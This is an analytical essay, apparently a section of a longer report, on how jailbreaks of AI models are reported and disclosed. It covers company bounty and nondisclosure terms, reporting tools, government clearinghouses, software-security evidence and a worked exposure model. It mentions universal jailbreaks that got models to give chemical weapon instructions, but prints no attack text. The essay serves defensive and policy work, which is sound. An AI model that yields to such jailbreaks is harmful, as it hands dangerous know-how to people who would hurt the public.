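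By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak added no capability, so the scale would rate it "informational." Anthropic, which is in a dispute with its government, helped write a scale that supports its own side. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and it is sensible to measure danger against what is already available. But the rating depends heavily on which tools the assessor chooses for comparison and how hard they test them, and so far the assessor is usually the developer. The scale also covers only hacking, and jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons have no comparable public standard.

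### Where a researcher can send a report

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40% paid for valid reports through bug bounties, 16% had unpaid programs, and 8% gave only a contact address. Companies that develop their own models did better, with only 8% lacking a channel, but many of the other companies sell data analysis tools that outsiders can't easily attack.

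Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI-specific flaws, and those that did accepted reports of some kinds much more often than others. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it. Nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, the kind of theft used to recover part of two OpenAI models in 2024, accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted those.

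Companies gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks and similar problems. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them "may be completely infeasible". The first reason makes sense for ordinary software, where a flaw matters mainly if one user can harm another through it. It doesn't fit a user who wants help making a weapon, because the people in danger aren't using the chatbot. The second reason reflects a real difficulty, since a company that pays for every jailbreak could keep receiving them indefinitely, but it could still accept reports of the most serious ones.

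The situation had changed only partly by August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the leading developers in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they had.

Google pointed users to the feedback buttons in its products. The buttons let Barton-Cooper and Gleave mark an answer as unsafe, but not explain the technique behind it or find out whether anyone had read the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

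Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to this silence, because a written record of a known danger might help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason, and understaffed safety teams could also explain the silence.

### Bug bounties and nondisclosure agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The company grades each report by unpublished criteria. Anthropic forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the program without its consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

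Some secrecy is necessary, since a working jailbreak that elicits weapons instructions could do great harm before the company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy for full prompts and dangerous answers, but they object that the agreements have no end date. In coordinated disclosure, a set publication date gives the company a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Without one, the company decides whether the public ever learns about the flaw or how long the fix took.

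The agreements may also leave other companies exposed. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but a participant who finds one can't be sure the agreement allows them to warn a second company. The agreements may also deter some capable people from taking part. Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounties, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

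Anthropic's program for hacking jailbreaks, which it opened after the Fable 5 suspension, has very different terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Participants may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It has promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and to start on countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

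Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programs to outside pressure, arguing that the suspension gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show that it handled hacking jailbreaks well. The timing fits that explanation, but the programs also deal with different dangers. Software makers can fix a vulnerability after someone reveals it, while instructions for a weapon stay dangerous indefinitely. That would justify stricter rules about what participants publish, but not permanent silence about whether a company fixed the problem.

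Both authors look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms. Their description of the existing terms is still reliable because they quote the companies' own documents. Their judgment that companies play down the severity of reports is harder to verify, since the grading criteria and most of the reports are secret.

### Which flaws call for advance notice

Transluce, a nonprofit AI evaluator, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy addresses when a developer should hear about a flaw before the public does, and it divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws.

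Transluce counts a problem as a security vulnerability if it is reproducible, widely considered undesirable, able to give malicious users meaningful help in the near term, and fixable by a specific change that the developer can feasibly make. This category includes the most severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce tells the developer first and will generally wait no longer than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making a genuine effort. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023 waited 90 days.

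Behavioral flaws include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. Secrecy is less useful for these flaws because an attacker gains little from learning that a chatbot flatters people, while customers can use the information to choose a safer product.

The distinction is useful because it bases secrecy on who would benefit from the information. But universal jailbreaks are hard to classify this way. Developers can usually block a particular jailbreak, but the underlying weakness remains, and Google thinks a complete fix may be infeasible. Under a strict reading of the third condition, the most dangerous jailbreaks might not count as security vulnerabilities.

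Transluce's disclosure policy has several exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially for open-weight models. It may keep some attack text private so it can later test fixes on examples the developer hasn't seen. It may give no advance notice to companies that have retaliated against researchers. A nondisclosure agreement can override the policy, so the 60-day limit may not apply to flaws Transluce finds through privileged access.

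### One report for many companies

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models may have to report it through several different systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and public incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Three systems let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organizations. Only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even for someone who just wants to report it.

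Many AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Some people who find jailbreaks may therefore post them on social media because they don't know where else to report them.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, including several AI developers. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, has six required fields, and shows others only when they are relevant. It produces a standard report that the researcher can send to every affected company, to security organizations and to incident databases. Filling out a dozen separate forms instead could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). At its release on July 1, the tool was still a demonstration that could deliver reports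 to only a few organizations.

FLARE-AI's most promising connection is to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to vendors since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, contact all the affected companies. They can also publish a notice and give a flaw a number in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, which would make jailbreaks easier to trace.

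CERT/CC can bring a report to a company's attention, but the company decides whether to act on it. Barton-Cooper already had SpaceXAI's address, so a better form would not have helped him there. A company might find it harder to ignore a report from an established organization that has also contacted its competitors.

### What governments have set up

The US government created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but it wasn't designed for jailbreaks. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dated June 2, directed the Treasury and several security agencies to set it up with industry. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws in ordinary software, confirm them and distribute patches. The order doesn't mention flaws in the safeguards of AI models.

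The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. The law firm McDonald Hopkins, in *Gold Eagle Initiative*, noted that it was unclear how the system would work and that it was not open to the public. Independent researchers therefore could not submit jailbreaks to it directly.

The same order invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It described this as voluntary and ruled out using that part of the order to create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government used a different power, export controls, to restrict a model already on sale. Anthropic said it supported giving the government authority to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

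Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, to let it test the new safeguards, and to take part in the clearinghouse. These commitments give officials a better chance of hearing about a jailbreak from the developer before deciding how to respond, but they are voluntary and cover only one company.

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have encouraged companies to adapt their disclosure programs for software flaws to cover ways around AI safeguards. Some laws are also beginning to require companies to report incidents, and Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act as an example. They define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation in the real world. A duty to report incidents in this sense would generally not cover a jailbreak that a researcher finds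 before anyone misuses it, when a warning is most useful.

### Pliny's decision

There is no common procedure, so much depends on individual researchers. The best known is an anonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator. Shortly after Fable 5's release in June, Pliny publicly claimed to have "liberated" it from its safeguards, as SecurityWeek reported, and Anthropic disputed the claim. In July, Pliny claimed to have found a universal jailbreak but withheld it.

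If the claim was true, withholding the technique kept it from people who would have copied it. Withholding it also prevented outsiders from checking the claim, and a developer can fix a jailbreak only if someone gives it the details. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty terms for weapons-related jailbreaks, a researcher who does so may never be able to discuss the discovery publicly.

Some people may publish a jailbreak rather than report it privately, because publishing brings attention and can force a company to respond quickly. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, some people might sell jailbreaks to criminals. Someone who reports a hacking jailbreak through Anthropic's open program receives no money but can take public credit for it later.

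## Arguments over publication and what each kind of attack implies

People who argue about publishing attacks on AI usually take their reasons from software security, where researchers routinely publish flaws after warning the vendor. The evidence from software is more mixed than they tend to assume, and it supports publishing mainly when someone can fix the flaw.

### The evidence from software

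In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether disclosure made anyone safer. When a vendor announces a flaw and releases a fix, criminals learn about the flaw too, and many users take months to install the fix. The break-ins that follow have a cost, C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no break-ins at all. But there is a probability p that a criminal will find the same flaw and exploit it secretly, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the public phase begins anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost only if

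p·(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the public phase costs 100 and the secret phase 25, for example, p has to be above 80%.

Rescorla estimated p from a US government database of flaws. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, reports about a program should become rarer as it ages, and someone else would probably find a flaw that one person ignored. Rescorla found no clear decline in reports for four operating systems. The reading of the data most favorable to disclosure still gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years. Simon (2004), replying on a cryptography mailing list, disagreed that one person's discoveries are unrelated to another's, saying that long experience suggested the opposite.

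In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter found the decline that Rescorla hadn't. They traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, to the versions that introduced them. Reports of flaws present from the start fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two-thirds of these original flaws, though half of the reported ones had taken at least 2.6 years to find. They couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so a loss of interest may explain part of the decline. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both became more secure with age. Finding and fixing flaws does seem to slowly reduce the number left, at least in well-maintained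 software.

Rescorla also knew of no good evidence that embarrassment makes vendors work harder. In 2010 Ashish Arora and colleagues provided some by comparing when flaws became public with when vendors released patches. They found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Publishing working attack code has different effects from publishing a description of a flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study of 473 exploited flaws, which found that releasing code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat the problem as more urgent. Rescorla cites earlier research in which break-ins stayed fairly rare while only a description was available and rose dramatically once tools appeared. A description may be enough to put pressure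 on a vendor, and releasing code as well mostly saves attackers work.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras measured attacks on software flaws before and after the flaws were disclosed. They searched records from 11 million computers with Symantec security software and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Attackers had exploited these flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, but had used 15 of the 18 against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. This figure counts different malicious files, some of which were probably repackaged copies, so it overstates the increase in harm. The study covers only flaws that attackers had already found, so it can't show how often secrecy would have prevented them from finding a flaw.

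Both sides of the debate over publication can cite these results. Attackers can exploit a secret flaw for most of a year without anyone noticing, but publication brings in many more attackers.

### Why AI might be different

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote convincing text, but held back the largest versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics also borrowed from that field. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding the model back was futile.

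Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that reasoning from software might not apply to AI. They proposed judging a publication by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have acquired it anyway. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". The benefit to defenders depends on what they already knew, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute to everyone who needs it.

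Software flaws do well by these standards. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Many programs now install patches automatically, which Rescorla had said would strengthen the case for disclosure. Locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace all the locks in the system.

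Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be more like the locks, because it often exploits social habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

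Most of their examples involve people using AI to attack other people, whereas a jailbreak attacks the AI system itself. This changes the answer in two ways. A company that runs its own language model can distribute a fix more easily than most software makers, because a new filter protects every conversation at once. OpenAI needed only five days to block the variation that Dropbox's engineers reported in 2024. But unlike most software patches, the filter usually leaves the underlying weakness in place.

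Open-weight models are harder to fix than the locks, since their developers can't replace copies that people have already downloaded. Whether a language model is harder to patch than software depends on who runs the model and on whether the flaw is in the model or in something around it.

The form of a publication also determines who can use it. Anyone who can paste text can use a finished jailbreak prompt. A paper that explains only the method was once useful just to people who could program it, but coding agents can now rebuild many published jailbreaks in about half an hour, so the Goldilocks zone now includes people with little skill.

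Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if everyone relied on it, everything would be published. They suggest asking, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Carlini has remarked that someone else would have done his 2017 work just as well. That is a fair reason to give one paper less credit, but by this test it would not justify publishing something dangerous.

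### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the effect of publishing a flaw depends on whether anyone can fix it. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a product that people will use for another 24 months. Each month, attackers who don't yet know about the flaw have a 5% chance of discovering it. A month counts as exposed if attackers know about the flaw and nobody has fixed it.

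If the researcher says nothing and nobody fixes the flaw, the chance that attackers know about it is 5% in the first month, 9.75% in the second and 71% in the last. Adding up all 24 chances gives the expected number of exposed months:

(1 − 0.95) + (1 − 0.95²) + … + (1 − 0.95²⁴) ≈ 10.5.

If the researcher publishes immediately and the vendor needs a month to fix the flaw, the system is exposed for 1 month. If nobody can fix it, the system is exposed for 24 months. If the researcher instead tells only the vendor, who fixes the flaw after a month, attackers have a 5% chance of finding it first, so the expected exposure is 0.05 months.

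If a flaw can be fixed, publishing it is much better than staying silent (1 month against 10.5), and reporting it privately is better still. If the flaw can't be fixed, staying silent is better than publishing (10.5 months against 24), and reporting it privately is no better than silence because the vendor can't act on the report.

The next table repeats the calculation with other rediscovery rates.

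| Choice | 0.5% a month | 5% a month | 50% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, no fix | 1.4 | 10.5 | 23 |
| Publication, fix after one month | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Publication, no fix possible | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Private report, fix after one month | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The lowest rate is close to an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) summarizes RAND's finding that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of secret flaws within a year, or roughly 0.5% a month. At that rate, silence is almost as good as publication with a quick fix. Silence becomes better if the rate falls below about 0.34% a month, or 4% a year, which is essentially Rescorla's argument. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris found more overlap. Other people had also found 12.7% of the flaws in their records, ranging from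 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android phones. This is a share of all flaws rather than a monthly rate, so it doesn't fit directly into the table.

AI has probably made these estimates too low. In April 2026 the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). The project now treats these bugs as public from the start because, according to new documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find the same one on the same day. These duplicate reports come from people trying to help, but attackers can use the same tools. If rediscovery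 is this fast, keeping even an unfixable flaw secret gains very little, and a vendor that takes a month to fix a fixable one is running a large risk.

It is unclear whether people rediscover jailbreaks as quickly. Hundreds of people have probably thought of using role-play independently, while the UK AI Security Institute's attack on the strongest classifiers took a specialist team to develop. Secrecy is most valuable for attacks that, like the institute's, are hard to develop.

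The example treats every exposed month as equally harmful, which favors publication. Bilge and Dumitras's results suggest that a month in which everyone knows about a flaw is much worse than one in which only a few attackers do. At the 5% rate, if a public month is more than about 10.5 times as harmful as a secret one, silence does less harm than immediate publication even when the vendor can fix the flaw in a month, though private reporting still does less harm than either.

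But private reporting works only if the vendor acts. Suppose the vendor ignores the report, the researcher publishes after three months, and publicity then leads to a fix within a month. The expected exposure is about 0.3 months before publication and 1 month after, or 1.3 months in total. If the researcher had agreed to stay silent indefinitely, the expected exposure would have been 10.5 months. This is the argument for a deadline. It is weaker when a month of exposure does much more harm after publication than before it, and it fails if the vendor has no fix to make.

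### Publishing openly

The record of image defenses is the best argument for open publication. Outsiders could break those defenses because the designers had published them, and later researchers learned from the attacks because they were published too. Almost nobody relied on the broken defenses, so publishing the attacks exposed few people to harm.

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason not to restrict attacks. The defender may not deserve protection, although discussions of disclosure usually assume it does. It may be a government that uses facial recognition to identify protesters, for example. Membership inference could help someone prove that a company put their face in its database, and attacks that reveal how a credit-scoring model works could show that it discriminates by race or gender. A rule that kept all attacks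 between researchers and vendors would take these tools away from the people these systems judge.

Publication doesn't always help those people. Albert and colleagues describe an arms race in which protesters wear masks, then specially patterned clothing, then printed eyeglasses. The state counters each method and finally switches to recognizing people by their irises or the way they walk. The people running the surveillance can also read published methods for evading it. The argument is also weak for jailbreaks that produce weapons instructions, because the safeguards against them mostly protect the general public.

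### Fewer jailbreak papers

Javier Rando wants researchers to write fewer jailbreak papers, mainly because the field learns little from most of them. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, published on ICLR Blogposts, an essay site of the ICLR conference, he compares the literature to the long competition for slightly better scores on ImageNet. A typical paper takes a model known to be vulnerable to some method and shows that a variation of that method succeeds 5% more often. Researchers still test defenses with Andy Zou's original 2023 attack instead of its many slightly improved versions.

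Rando would keep papers that break a defense whose designers claim it is robust, reveal a new type of weakness, or examine a new kind of system, such as agents. He would discourage papers that only present another fictional scenario or another way to encode a request. He cites the buffer overflow, a classic programming error, as a precedent. After a famous article explained how to exploit it, researchers moved on to new kinds of attack and defense rather than writing a paper about every program that had the error.

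Rescorla made almost the same distinction for a different reason. His doubts applied to routine reports of new flaws of a known type, but he thought research on new types might well be worthwhile. Together the two arguments make a strong case against publishing routine jailbreak papers, which add little knowledge but give attackers another working technique.

Some of Rando's colleagues replied that incremental work trains people and builds a community that may later make a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather people learned on more promising problems.

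He sees little value in showing that a small change to an attack gets past a vendor's patch, because everyone knows that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. That is a fair objection to a conference paper, but the vendor still needs to hear about the bypass, and a short private report is a better way to tell them than a paper.

### Withholding the details

Researchers can also publish a result without everything needed to repeat it. Shevlane and Dafoe list what a team can release or withhold, including the basic idea, detailed results, code, data and an easy-to-use tool. Each helps different people. Skilled attackers can rebuild the code from a good description, so withholding the code mostly stops unskilled ones. This also answers the Brown students, who showed that some people could copy GPT-2, because most people who might have misused it couldn't have copied it.

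Withholding details can make an attack much harder to copy, as it did for the UK AI Security Institute's attack on safeguard classifiers. Withholding attack prompts helps less when others can generate new ones. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three leading models in conversations of up to ten rounds and withheld the attack prompts, but released the language model trained to write them.

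The main drawback of partial release is that outsiders can't check the work. A company could dismiss a real attack as exaggerated, or a researcher could exaggerate one. Giving the full details to a few trusted testers, who then confirm the result publicly, would avoid much of this problem. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that publishing a paper without code often prompts others to write some, so partial release may only delay misuse. That delay may be long enough for a company to fix a hosted model.

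### Protecting researchers and sharing reports

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a proposal by 34 authors from security, law, policy and machine learning. Many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected companies. This is partly for legal reasons, since testing safeguards can require reverse engineering and automated data collection, which a company's terms of service may forbid. Under the proposal, companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, a commitment called a safe harbor.

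They also designed a standard flaw report, which identifies the system, the time of the test, the policy the flaw violates and the steps to reproduce it. For harmful outputs, they recommend stating how often the flaw occurs. This frequency matters more for language models than for most software, because the same prompt may succeed only once in ten tries. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected, including model developers, companies that host models and makers of apps built on them. The public would learn about the flaw after a delay.

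Safe harbor seems worth adopting whatever one thinks about publication, since a company can't fix a flaw that a researcher is too frightened to report. But a researcher trying to extract weapons instructions looks just like a criminal doing the same, so companies may reasonably require researchers to register before they test the most dangerous subjects. That would exclude some of the independent people the proposal is meant to protect.

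### A clearinghouse with an embargo

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more powerful central body, a clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, and alert all affected companies and the relevant government agencies at the same time. An embargo would give the companies a limited period to fix the problem. Afterward the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the companies, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

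The embargo depends on companies being able to do something useful in a few months. Google argues that jailbreaks require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and don't suit a disclosure program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing just a few examples. They could both be right, since blocking a class of attacks is quicker than making a model that nobody can jailbreak, and an embargo only requires companies to block the class. The clearinghouse would still need a rule for reports that have no fix, because publishing them on schedule would be the worst choice in the invented example.

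A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for many companies' models, which spies and criminals would want to steal. Alerting more people would make a leak more likely. The clearinghouse could reduce that risk by deleting full prompts once companies have confirmed a fix. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5, involving governments may make companies less willing to cooperate if any report could take a product off the market. A common severity standard would help by giving officials something better to rely on than one company's account.

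CERT/CC already does similar work for software, so the proposal is plausible. In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies to narrow their nondisclosure agreements so that researchers could inform governments and other affected companies, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

### Does secrecy protect the public or the vendor?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that current agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Companies like to advertise how long their models withstood outside testers, so they have a reason to play down a successful attack, and agreements that cover even resolved jailbreaks make this easy.

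A company has good reason to withhold the prompt even then, because a variation might work on the same model, or the original might work on a competitor's. But the company could tell customers and regulators a great deal, and attackers almost nothing, by publishing that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how many weeks it took to block. The prospect of bad statistics might also encourage faster fixes, as disclosure did in Arora's study. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left benefits such as accountability out of their framework, so a publication that looks slightly harmful by their standards may still be worthwhile.

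Secrecy that serves only the vendor may also be short-lived. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that legal threats or broken promises from vendors can lead researchers to publish flaws, and cite an independent researcher who recently published six in Microsoft products.

### Matching the choice to the attack

No single rule fits every attack, and general methods are the hardest case. Adversarial training and proper tests of image defenses both depended on published gradient-based attacks, but a general method can stay useful to attackers for years, and no vendor can fix it. It seems best to publish the method and demonstrate it on research models, while treating any version that works on a commercial product as a separate flaw. The claimed benefit to defenders should be specific, such as a better test or new training data, because nearly any attack could be said to raise awareness.

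For open-weight models, whether to publish an attack depends largely on how hard it is to find. If anyone can remove a model's safeguards in an afternoon, withholding the method protects almost nobody, and people deciding whether to release or use the model need to know how easily the safeguards can be removed. The case for keeping details secret permanently is strongest for a new, hard-to-find attack on a very capable open model, because publication can't lead to a fix for the copies people already have.

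| Kind of attack | What to disclose | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixable flaw in a product or dataset | Tell the owner first, set a deadline of two or three months, then publish in full | A fix ends the exposure, and the deadline gives the owner a reason to make one |
| Disproof of a defense | Publish in full with code, after warning anyone who has deployed the defense | People stop relying on protection they never had, and others can check the result |
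| General method | Publish the method with tests on research models, and report working attacks on products privately | Defenders need it for testing and training, but no vendor can fix it |
| Ready-made jailbreak | Report it to every affected company, then publish its type, success rate and time to fix, without the text | Anyone can copy the text, and blocking it leaves the weakness in place |
| Attack on open weights | Warn the developer and publish how badly the safeguards failed, but withhold the steps if others are unlikely to find them soon | Nobody can repair downloaded copies, but users and governments need to know the risk |
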